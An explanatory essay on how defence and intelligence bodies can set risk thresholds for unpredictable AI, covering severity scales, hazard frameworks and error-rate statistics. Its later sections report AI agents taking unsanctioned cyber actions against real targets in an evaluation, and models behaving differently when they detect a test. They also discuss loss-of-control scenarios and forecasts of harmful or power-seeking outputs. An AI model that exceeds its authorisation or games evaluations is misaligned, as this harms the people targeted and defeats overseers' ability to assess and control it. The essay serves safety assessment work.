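# Setting risk thresholds for unpredictable AI systems in national security

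## What a risk threshold is and why unpredictable AI makes one hard to set

A risk threshold is the combination of severity and likelihood above which an organisation must either reduce a risk or not use the system that causes it. Safety engineers have used such limits since the early decades of nuclear power. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now need them for artificial intelligence (AI), but the usual methods are hard to apply because nobody, including the developers, can fully predict what an AI system will do in service.

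Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, measured in deaths, money, violations of law or, between armed states, escalation. Likelihood is the probability or frequency of the harm, always stated per unit, such as per use or per year. Risk combines the two. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues call this combination "risk magnitude" in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

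Whether a risk of a given size is acceptable depends on who bears it and what they want. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society or organisation will bear, and risk appetite is how much it will take on in pursuit of its aims. Blanchard and colleagues use the two terms almost interchangeably, but the distinction is useful in practice. An army that fields a new weapon has an appetite for the risk because it expects to gain something. The people who live near the battlefield gain nothing from the weapon, so they can only tolerate the risk or refuse to.

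A risk threshold puts risk tolerance into practice. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe it as the level of exposure above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk. They use nuclear power as their model. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that its risk should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living. They found that legislatures and international bodies had not yet agreed on any risk tolerance for AI.

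For example, a city might allow driverless taxis as long as fatal crashes stay below one per hundred million miles (an illustrative figure). This threshold combines a severity, death, with a likelihood, one per hundred million miles. The residents' willingness to live with that many deaths is their risk tolerance, while the taxi company, which earns the fares, may have an appetite for more risk. The unit matters because a limit per mile allows more fatal crashes as the fleet grows. At exactly the limit, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a year has a fatal crash every two years on average, while a fleet ten times as large has five a year. Residents might well tolerate the small fleet but not the large one.

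The retired British general Chris Deverell also used the example of driverless taxis in *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. He argued that people in parts of California and Arizona have decided that the chance of an accident is no reason to do without these taxis, which may eventually prove safer than human drivers. Khlaaf and Myers West reject a more general test for defence, under which a system is acceptable whenever it errs less often than a person, arguing that AI fails in ways that are unlike human failure and much harder to foresee. The human error rate is still useful because it shows how often people would err without the system. But a commander also needs to know when and where a machine will fail, which an average error rate doesn't show.

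### The predictability problem

A military system may have no record like the one a taxi fleet builds up over millions of miles of similar roads, and its surroundings may change by the week. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) named the resulting difficulty "the predictability problem" in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, written for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. The problem is that any such prediction has limited certainty when the system is deployed.

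They argue that an AI system passes through so many stages of design, development and deployment that nobody can account for every source of error or every behaviour that may emerge. Testing cannot find them all, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2^784 forms (about 10^236), and testers only ever see a sample. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes to an input may change the output drastically, so results from tested cases may not hold for untested ones. An adversary can exploit this. According to the Royal Society (2026), all AI classifiers seem vulnerable to altered images that look unchanged to a person but that the system misreads. Classifiers also make mistakes when no adversary is present.

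Taddeo and colleagues also argue that even if the developers had made no errors, the system could still produce outcomes that are formally correct, unwanted and impossible to foresee at deployment. This part of their argument matters more for thresholds. Deverell illustrated unpredictability with move 37 in the match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a legal and strong move that no human player would have expected. Similarly, an AI logistics planner that must find the fastest route for an armed convoy might send it through a disputed border strip. The route would satisfy every constraint the developers wrote down, but it could start a war. A search for faults would find none, and an error rate from testing would also miss the case, because a test compares the output with the specification, and here the two agree.

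Language models have made the problem widely familiar. Taddeo, speaking on the same podcast as Deverell, counted their hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) as this kind of unpredictable behaviour. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies the point to language models that advise commanders. These models repeat misinformation and find patterns where none exist. Long exchanges and novel operational conditions are among the conditions that trigger such failures.

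In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines could develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, disputed this. Some limits on predicting a program's behaviour have been proved mathematically. Rice's theorem, from the same period, shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, so it does not show that any particular AI system is impossible to verify.

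### How much predictability a threshold needs

Predictability is a matter of degree. Blanchard and colleagues place weapon systems on a spectrum from entirely predictable to completely unpredictable. They expect neither extreme in practice, because a fully predictable machine would have little ability to adapt, and no military would, or should, field a fully unpredictable one. This complicates proposals to ban unpredictable weapons, because a ban would have to specify how much unpredictability is too much.

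Unpredictability also has bounds, because a system can only do what its hardware and software permit. Blanchard and colleagues call this range its affordances. A program that labels photographs may mislabel any of them, but it cannot open fire. If its output is connected to a gun, the range of possible harm changes, although the program is the same. An assessor who has no idea how often a system will misbehave can therefore often still say what the worst misbehaviour could be, so severity is usually easier to estimate than likelihood.

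Whether unpredictability matters depends on the harm a system can do. *Instrumental Robots* contrasts a chess engine, whose moves nobody can foresee but which can hurt no one, with an armed robot that engages enemy combatants just as unpredictably. The paper argues that knowingly choosing to use such a robot is reckless. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a related point about generative systems, which people use partly because the output is new to them. A threshold requires a forecast of harm, which can be much less detailed than a forecast of behaviour. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) notes that people predict the outcome of common physical processes without tracking particular atoms. This comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike atoms, may face an opponent looking for the one situation in which the usual pattern fails.

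### Randomness and ignorance

An outcome can be unpredictable because it is random or because the observer lacks knowledge. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. The roll of a fair die is random, so nobody knows the next number, although everyone knows the odds. If a sealed machine follows a fixed rule, its next output is already settled, but an observer who doesn't know the rule can't predict it.

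AI systems involve both randomness and uncertainty from lack of knowledge. An image classifier whose settings no longer change will normally return the same answer to the same image every time, so the uncertainty comes from not knowing which images it will get wrong. Language models usually add randomness, because they pick each next word by weighted chance. Weather, traffic and the enemy's choices add more.

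This difference matters a great deal when setting a threshold, as a thought experiment of Deverell's shows. Imagine a weapon system that has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of three steps: identifying and locating a target correctly, selecting the right weapon, and hitting the target lawfully. Deverell asked why armed forces should not use such a system at some such level of confidence. If each figure holds given that the previous step succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds in 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 of uses, or about 97%, and something goes wrong in about three uses out of a hundred. If those failures were random, a commander could plan around them. But if they all came from snow on the ground, which made up 3% of the test conditions, the system would work all summer and fail every time in the first snowy week of winter, as would every other copy of it. The average failure rate is the same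 in both cases, but a threshold of "no more than three failures per hundred uses" would protect civilians only if the failures were random.

Testing can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty that comes from chance. Testing a classifier in snow reveals the fault, whereas throwing a die more often never makes the next throw easier to guess. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* can therefore hold both that unpredictability may be inherent in language models and that thorough evaluation makes the predictability problem smaller. The unpredictability that remains has to be estimated. The danger at this stage is to present a figure that rests on ignorance as though it were a known probability, like the odds on a die.

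### What the 2022 report recommends

Taddeo and colleagues made eight recommendations, the central one being that governments should assess the team of people and machine rather than the AI system alone. The case for this is strong, because a wrong output harms nobody until a person or another machine acts on it, and the chance of that depends on training, workload and procedure. A briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) likewise treats the human–machine ecosystem as often the right unit of analysis. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) goes further and asks defence organisations to think of people as working with these systems rather than merely using them, since some unpredictability and opacity will probably always remain.

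The evidence does not support the view that having a person in the team makes the team safe. *Human control redressed* reports an experiment in which people were worse at predicting an AI's performance than other people's, were unaware of the difference, and overestimated their own skill at prediction. The experiment covered one task and one generation of AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained operators. But it does show that predictability depends on the observer as well as the system, and that an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that a system is predictable to them. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* notes that soldiers often have very little time and little chance to seek outside help.

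The 2022 report also asks for shared standards on how to compose such teams, certification schemes that assess predictability, and procedures for auditing the teams. It says officials should count the predictability problem, along with its possible effects on human rights and democratic values, among the costs when they weigh the costs and benefits of a deployment. The report suggests managing the remaining risk by adapting ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a British safety principle under which an operator keeps reducing a tolerable risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Taddeo and colleagues add that such a framework would not be enough without further policy, guidance and training.

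Their last principle directly affects where to set the threshold: the higher the impact of the decisions a system supports, the lower the acceptable risk. This can be read in two ways. A hypothetical agency might accept a failure that kills one person once in 1,000 uses. On the weaker reading, it should also accept a failure that kills ten people once in 10,000 uses, which keeps the average number of deaths per use the same. On the stronger reading, it should accept the ten-death failure only if it is even rarer, because losing ten people at once is worse than losing one person ten times. Choosing between these readings is a value judgement that testing the system cannot settle.

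### Where the question arises

These questions arise in uses ranging from desk work to weapons. In Deverell's summary, Taddeo orders the uses from sustainment and support, to adversarial uses without physical force, to adversarial uses with physical force. The consequences of mistakes become more serious at each step.

Autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without another agent's intervention, carry the highest risk. The law that governs them developed around other kinds of weapons. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* points out that states negotiated almost all of international humanitarian law on the assumption that a commander understands a weapon well enough to expect specific results from it. Targeting support systems make recommendations but leave the decision to a person, so their risk depends heavily on how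 closely that person checks the recommendations.

In intelligence analysis, the harm is a wrong judgement that reaches a decision-maker. When Rishi Sunak's UK government published a CETaS report on the subject, it said AI tools could find patterns and anomalies that humans cannot, so an analyst may be unable to confirm them. A later study of strategic warning by CETaS and the American think tank SCSP (2025) lists scarce and inconsistent data and the modelling of individual leaders' decisions among the challenges. Cyber agents, which are programs that attack or defend computer networks with little supervision, can take many kinds of action and act quickly. An automated reply to an intrusion could start a conflict that no government chose.

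Nuclear warning systems fit the ordering badly. Software that searches satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch uses no force, yet a false alarm could contribute to nuclear war. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that trained systems can produce unpredictable outputs in situations outside their training data. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so a warning system can't be trained on data from a real one.

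Setting a threshold follows the same order in all five uses. Assessors describe the system as people will actually operate it and grade the harm it could do. They estimate how likely each harm is, including harm from failures that nobody has yet seen, and draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable combinations of severity and likelihood. The position of that line depends on how much risk is tolerable, which must be decided by people with the authority to answer for it. The assessors then correct for weak background knowledge, meaning the data, assumptions and understanding behind their estimates. Some developers skip the estimate and use a model's measured abilities as a proxy for risk. In either case, an official must approve the deployment, attach conditions to it or refuse it.

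## Describing the deployed system and grading the harm it could do

In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, an army uses an AI tool to search aerial imagery for vehicles that may be military targets. The tool flags 200 vehicles a day, or 73,000 a year, and an analyst checks every flag. The army is worried about a strike on a civilian vehicle, such as a crowded bus, that kills ten or more people.

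A strike that kills a lone driver would also be a grave harm, but the army's assessors would have to treat it separately because its severity and likelihood would be different. They would also treat separately the case where the tool misses an enemy vehicle that later kills soldiers.

### What the assessors have to describe

A town council could use the tool's model to count cars at a junction, where a mistake would spoil a traffic survey. Assessors therefore have to consider the mission and its surroundings as well as the human-machine team. Blanchard and colleagues judge the acceptability of "a specific technical configuration in a specific context".

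Military engineers worked this way long before AI became common. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a system as including personnel, data and services as well as hardware and software, all serving a designated function in a stated environment. When an official accepts a risk, the government must keep a record of the system's configuration for the life of the system. If experience in the field later shows that the risk is higher or lower than first thought, an official must accept the revised risk.

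For the vehicle tool, the description would cover the model version, the type of imagery, the terrain and season, the number of analysts, and the rules for acting on a confirmed flag. Changing any of these can change the risk. If one analyst checks all 200 flags in an eight-hour shift, each flag gets less than two and a half minutes. If an offensive doubles the number of flags, each gets 72 seconds, which makes the check that protects the bus much weaker even though the model is the same.

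Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also recommend starting with a system's surroundings, because people still understand too little about how an AI's abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. They ask assessors to describe the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the use case and the environment. Affordances are the outside resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. For example, a data link from the vehicle tool to an artillery battery would be an affordance, and authorisation to send coordinates down that link without a person's approval would be a permission.

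They advise granting only the permissions a task needs, and warn that advanced systems may in future manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. Even tight permissions limit only what the system does directly, so a tool that can only flag vehicles can still cause a strike if the analyst accepts what it flags.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Blanchard and colleagues describe how harm arises by adapting a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and from later work that extended it. They argue that climate change and autonomous weapons pose similar problems because in both, many factors interact and the result depends heavily on the place and the people. The scheme has four determinants of risk.

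A hazard is a potential source of harm. A weapon that carries cluster munitions is a greater hazard than one whose munitions have a small blast radius. Longer range also increases the hazard, because operators hundreds of miles away understand the situation less well and have less time to react. The vehicle tool's main hazard is that it tends to mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

Exposure covers everything within the hazard's reach, including civilians near the fighting, friendly ground troops, bridges, power plants and groundwater. Blanchard and colleagues also include legal principles, such as the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. Principles are not exposed in quite the same way as people or infrastructure, but listing them reminds assessors of harm that a casualty count would not include.

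Vulnerability is what makes the exposed people or things easier to harm. Some civilians cannot afford to leave a combat zone, and others depend on medical devices that a nearby strike could disrupt. Soldiers are more vulnerable if they have had little training with a weapon or rely on it too much.

Response means the measures that reduce the risk. Engineers can confine a weapon to a set area, limit how long it operates or add a remote off switch. Commanders can delay an attack until fewer civilians are nearby. Governments can require audits and certification, although Blanchard and colleagues find that few such legal measures yet do much to reduce the risk.

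Each determinant is made up of individual factors, called drivers, which can interact in three ways. Drivers aggregate when they add to the same risk independently. For the vehicle tool, an outdated road map and a worn camera lens might each cause some false flags. Drivers compound when they act in combination. Haze could make the tool more likely to misread a bus and make the mistake harder for the analyst to spot. Drivers cascade when one sets off the next. A false flag might draw a second sensor to the same bus, an officer might take the extra attention as confirmation, and a strike might follow.

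Compounding is the easiest of these to underestimate. An assessor who measures the tool's errors and the analyst's errors separately, each on an average day, would miss that both get worse in haze.

Blanchard and colleagues also consider risks from outside the system. Political pressure may push a weapon into service before anyone has tested it in every likely kind of conflict, and allies on a joint mission may follow different rules for using it. Very strict regulation could also keep armed forces from using a system that would have protected civilians better.

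The scheme helps assessors find what they have left out, but it has weaknesses as a basis for grading. According to Blanchard and colleagues, all four determinants generally influence severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. That division is too simple for the vehicle tool, because the number of buses on the road affects how often a mistaken strike would hit one. The categories also overlap. An analyst's excessive trust in the tool could count as a vulnerability or as a weak response, and an assessor who lists it under both would count it twice. The scheme also sets no weights for the determinants, so two competent teams could describe the same weapon in the same terms and still grade it differently.

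### Two scales for severity

Once the assessors know what could go wrong, they grade how bad it would be. The US military standard has four categories of severity, and an outcome falls into a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria for harm to people, financial loss or environmental damage. The assessors then pair the category with a level of probability in a risk matrix.

The UK's scale comes from the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified study of the most serious dangers to the country. Its public version is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The limits for deaths and costs below come from the previous edition, the *National Risk Register* (2025). They seem to be unchanged, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the same upper limits for a "moderate" impact in the 2026 edition.

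| Level | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| US 4, negligible | Injury or illness without a lost work day | Under $100,000 |
| US 3, marginal | Injury or illness with at least one lost work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| US 2, critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| US 1, catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
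| UK 1, minor | 1–8 deaths | Millions of pounds |
| UK 2, limited | 9–40 deaths | Tens of millions |
| UK 3, moderate | 41–200 deaths | Hundreds of millions |
| UK 4, significant | 201–1,000 deaths | Billions |
| UK 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions |

The two scales number their levels in opposite directions and give the same event very different labels. A strike that kills ten people on a bus is "catastrophic" on the American scale, but its death toll falls in the "limited" band on the British one. The labels differ because the American scale is for accidents with military equipment and the British scale is for national emergencies. A threshold that forbids "catastrophic" harm is therefore unclear unless it names the scale.

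The bus strike may also fall outside the American standard's scale. The standard covers mishaps, which it defines as events that result in unintentional death, injury or damage. A pilot who destroys the bus intends to kill the people on board but is wrong about who they are. The definition does not make clear whether such deaths count as unintentional.

In September 2023 the Department of Defense revised the standard to give more attention to civilians. The revision added a definition of civilian harm and named civilian harm mitigation among the requirements a programme may have to meet. The plan behind the revision called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists no changes to the severity categories.

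*Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) includes displacement, lost livelihoods and lost access to essential goods among the effects of civilian harm. The standard's severity categories have no criterion for any of these. The financial criterion does not cover them either, because the standard's definition of monetary loss lists costs such as repairs, clean-up, injury and fines. In a second presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new revision would follow if the responsible council approved it.

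### The ceiling problem

The American scale puts an accident that kills one mechanic in its top category, along with the strike on the bus, and it would put a war that killed a million people there too. The lack of a higher category matters little when a faulty machine can at worst kill a few people nearby, but it is a serious defect when an AI system could help start a war. If the mechanic's death and the war were equally likely, the matrix would give them the same risk level, and a programme manager could spend the whole safety budget on preventing the mechanic's death without breaking the standard.

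The Department of Defense lets a programme use different definitions if they derive from the standard ones and the responsible part of the department formally approves them. A programme could therefore divide the top category by number of deaths, such as 1 to 9, 10 to 99, and so on.

The British scale has a higher ceiling. Each level's upper limit for deaths is five times that of the level below, which lets a short scale cover a wide range. But the top level covers everything above 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same score for deaths as a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands. If the levels continued in the same steps, a war that killed a million people would be at level 9. Assessors could avoid the ceiling by recording the estimated number of deaths beside the grade.

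### Severity and persistence in loss of control

Stix and colleagues devised a scale for loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. The scale's top level is human extinction. They rate events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more damage and halting any process it has already set off.

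They then distinguish three degrees of loss of control. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, recommends different legal obligations for each degree so that governments don't overreact to small failures or underprepare for large ones.

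Stix and colleagues derived the degrees from a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction. They based the line between deviation and bounded loss of control on a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Adjusted for inflation, the line is about $1.4 billion.

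Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used economic damage as a proxy for both axes, reasoning that longer-lasting harm usually costs more. Because they gave each scenario the same figure on both axes, all 12 lie on a diagonal line, and the chart has no example of an event that is severe but brief, or mild but hard to stop. The cheapest scenario cost about $30 billion, far above the line for deviation, so none of the 12 illustrates this mildest degree. Stix and colleagues describe their boundaries as approximate and invite others to improve the method.

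Measuring harm in money also understates it when the victims are poor. The strike on the bus would probably cost far less than $1.4 billion, so it would rank as a deviation, alongside inconveniences. Stix and colleagues suggest that later work could measure severity by the effect on people's health or wellbeing instead.

Persistence is still worth recording for a system as simple as the vehicle tool. Suppose a software update makes the tool mistake buses for troop carriers. If the army notices and switches it off, the false flags stop. But if other systems have already copied the flags into their own target lists, someone has to find and delete each copy, so the danger could last longer even with the same number of false flags.

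The UK government does not grade loss of control on its five-level scale. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include it, the minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, one that does damage gradually. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assess chronic risks by a separate method, but they must also show how AI could worsen sudden emergencies. This arrangement suits the slow effects of AI on jobs or public trust better than it suits a sudden failure in a weapon or warning system.

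### Harms that do not fit on one scale

Some of the harms that matter most in national security have little to do with the number of deaths. An attack that misses and kills nobody may still be unlawful, even though some attacks that kill civilians are lawful. A surveillance system that wrongly marks thousands of people as suspects may deprive many of them of privacy and some of liberty without injuring anyone. Even a weapon that never fires can do harm. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on communities living under drones, where some children stopped going to school and women had more miscarriages because of the stress.

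The UK government tries to capture such effects by scoring each emergency from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international effects (including violations of international law). Officials then combine the seven scores into one.

The method of combining the scores can change the result completely. Suppose a mistaken strike abroad scores 5 for its international effects and 0 on the other six dimensions (these numbers are again illustrative). The average score is about 0.7, which is below the lowest level on the scale, but the highest score is 5. An older edition, the UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies*, averaged the five dimensions it then used. The 2026 guide describes the overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences". This is better for rare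 harms that are terrible in one respect, because low scores elsewhere cannot dilute them. Its drawback is that an event catastrophic in one way could get the same grade as one catastrophic in all seven.

The British scores also primarily reflect harm inside the country, even when the event happens abroad, according to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The 2025 register gives a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies an impact of 4, one level below a failure of the national electricity network. This focus makes sense for officials who must prepare hospitals and power stations at home, but a defence ministry that copied the scale for its weapons would give too little weight to people abroad, whom those weapons are most likely to kill.

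Escalation is also hard to grade, because most of the harm depends on how other people respond. If the bus is near the border of a hostile state, the strike might lead to retaliation and then to war. It is clearer to treat "a strike that leads to war" as a separate outcome with its own likelihood, because adding the war to the severity of every mistaken strike would exaggerate most of them. Assessors should also record violations of law and rights separately from severity, because an attack can be unlawful even if its severity score is low.

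### The worst outcome or the average one

The same failure can have very different results, so assessors must decide which result to grade. Suppose an armed drone hits the wrong building 100 times. In 95 cases the building is empty, and in each of the other five it is an apartment block where 40 people die. The average is two deaths per mistake, which is the right figure for estimating total deaths over many years, but it doesn't show that a single mistake can kill 40 people.

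Both governments focus on the worse outcomes. The Department of Defense asks what a mishap "could result in". The UK government uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials have excluded highly unlikely variations. Assessors need some such limit because, with enough imagination, they could connect almost any military AI system to a nuclear war. If every system got the top grade, the grades wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

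For unpredictable systems, though, the British rule is partly circular. Officials need to know which variations are highly unlikely before they can exclude them, and they often do not know this about an AI system. A failure may seem highly unlikely only because nobody has tested for it.

Using the worst case can also lead an assessor to combine the severity of one event with the likelihood of another, when both must refer to the same event. If the assessor grades the drone by the 40 deaths in the apartment block but pairs that grade with the likelihood of hitting any wrong building, the risk comes out 20 times too high, because only one mistake in 20 kills anyone.

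The UK government reduces the problem by adding scenarios when versions of an emergency would have substantially different effects. The army could do the same with its vehicle tool. It would separately list strikes that kill one to nine people, strikes that kill ten or more, and strikes that lead to a wider conflict, and estimate how often each would happen in a year.

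## Estimating how likely an unforeseen failure is

Suppose the army tests its vehicle tool on archived imagery until the tool has raised 3,000 flags, and checkers find every one correct. (As before, all numbers for the vehicle tool are illustrative.) The error rate in the test is zero, but later flags could still be wrong. The army needs to know the highest error rate that remains plausible after this result.

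### What an error-free test shows

Let p be the probability that a flag is wrong, and assume that flags are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Each flag is correct with probability 1 − p, and n flags in a row are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the error rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians put the upper bound at the value of p that would give a clean run only a 5% chance:

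(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 correct flags, the 95% upper bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

The bound is an upper limit rather than a best guess, so the tool's real error rate may be far lower. The 95% means that if the real rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no errors. A single error in the 3,000 flags would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630.

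The rule also shows how much evidence a low bound requires. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the army would need three million correct flags in a row. At 200 flags a day, the tool would take 41 years to raise that many.

### From one flag to a year of flags

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds low, but the tool raises a great many flags. If each use goes wrong with probability p, then N independent uses all go right with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one failure is

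1 − (1 − p)^N

At the upper bound, the vehicle tool has an 18% chance of raising at least one wrong flag in a day and a 99.8% chance in a month. Over a year, a wrong flag is practically certain, so the expected number of wrong flags is more useful than the chance of at least one. This number is N × p, or 73,000 × 1/1,000 = 73.

Suppose the analysts miss 5% of these wrong flags, and one missed error in ten leads to the strike the army fears, on a civilian vehicle with ten or more people inside. The bound is then 73 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.365 strikes a year, or about one every 2.7 years.

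The same risk can look tiny or alarming depending on the unit used to report it. The probability of a strike is five in a million per flag, but the chance of at least one strike is 31% in a year and 84% in five years. An official might approve the tool after reading the first figure and reject it after reading the last.

The army would need about 110,000 correct flags in a row to bring the bound down to one strike in 100 years by testing the tool alone. The tool raises that many flags in 18 months of service. Improving the analysts' work may take less effort, since halving the share of errors they miss also halves the bound.

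Only the tool's error rate in this calculation comes from the rule of three, so the other two figures also need evidence. If the army got its 5% by planting 40 wrong flags in the analysts' queue and finding that they missed two, the real share could be as high as 15%, by the same 95% standard, because there were so few trials. This higher share alone would triple the bound to about 1.1 strikes a year.

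### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that conditions in service will resemble those in the test. If the army tested its tool on summer imagery, the result would not apply to snowy images. Suppose 5% of the year's flags come from snowy days, and the tool is wrong about one in ten of those. It would then raise 365 wrong flags within a few weeks, five times the supposed upper bound for the year.

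Errors also tend to cluster. If the 3,000 test flags came from only 30 flights, the flags from each flight would share the same light, weather and roads. In the worst case, the army would have 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

The tool's errors and the analysts' errors can also be linked. If the tool went wrong only in haze, and the analysts missed half of those errors, the bound would be 3.65 strikes a year instead of 0.365. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

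An error rate measured on test images may not hold against an adversary, who can choose what the tool is shown. A militia that discovered which roof markings made a bus look like a troop carrier could paint them on many buses to provoke an outrage. The probability of an error would then depend mainly on what the militia knew and wanted.

Checkers must also know the right answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI systems have no stable ground truth, so evaluators often compare them with people or older systems that nobody ever certified. The vehicle tool could have the same problem, since archived images rarely come with proof of who was in a vehicle. If the checkers are wrong about one vehicle in 500, their test cannot establish an error rate of one in 1,000.

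The system may also change after the test. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on models owned by another company, which may update them without notice. A new version of the vehicle tool would have no test record. The army could retest it on the stored images, but each reuse would weaken the test because developers could adjust the tool to do well on those particular images.

Finally, testing relies on a system behaving the same whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to behave differently, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model may behave differently in tests even if nobody designed it to, because test scenarios often contain signs that they are artificial.

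In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In October, AISI published an investigation into why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on. Replaying such a scenario with a newer model would not establish how that model behaves in deployment, because it might recognise the replay as a test.

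Such tests may still show that one model is worse than another, even if they can't be used to predict how often either will misbehave. Anthropic, the American company that developed the model in the incident, reported that the model did unusually badly on evaluations of related behaviour, such as recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries. The vehicle tool has little scope to behave strategically in a test because it only labels images, but an agent that plans its own actions has much more.

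Governments may also be unable to run the tests they need. In a 2026 Institute for Security and Technology survey of 111 people working in national security, respondents complained of chronic underinvestment in testing and a lack of independent evaluation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. An army in that position would have to rely on the company selling the tool for its error rate.

### Learning from near misses

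A test that records only passes and failures discards information. An engineer estimating how often a river will flood a town can learn a lot from years without a flood, because the highest water level each year shows how close the river came.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Because these models choose their words partly by chance, a request that a model almost always refuses may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. The researchers call this the request's elicitation probability. They estimated it either by repeating the request many times or, with less computation, from the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer.

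Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and a few have a much larger one. The highest probability found therefore tends to grow as more requests are sent, and Jones and colleagues showed that this growth follows a regular pattern. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores, a plot of the logarithm of the share of requests above each score should be roughly a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in service.

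They can then calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula for repeated use, except that each request has its own probability. Risk can build up even if no request is especially dangerous. For example, if each of 10,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the most effective request's chance of success in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests instead of only the extreme ones. It was also more accurate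 at forecasting how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for setting a threshold. With that margin, an estimate of 0.365 strikes a year could mean anywhere from one strike in 27 years to nearly four a year. But the rule of three is much less informative at this scale. After 900 trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 1 in 300 on the failure rate, which would allow up to 300 failures in 90,000 uses.

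The method solves only the problem of scale. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and they warn that adversaries may adapt. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in use. Each forecast is based on ten data points, so an unlucky sample can distort it.

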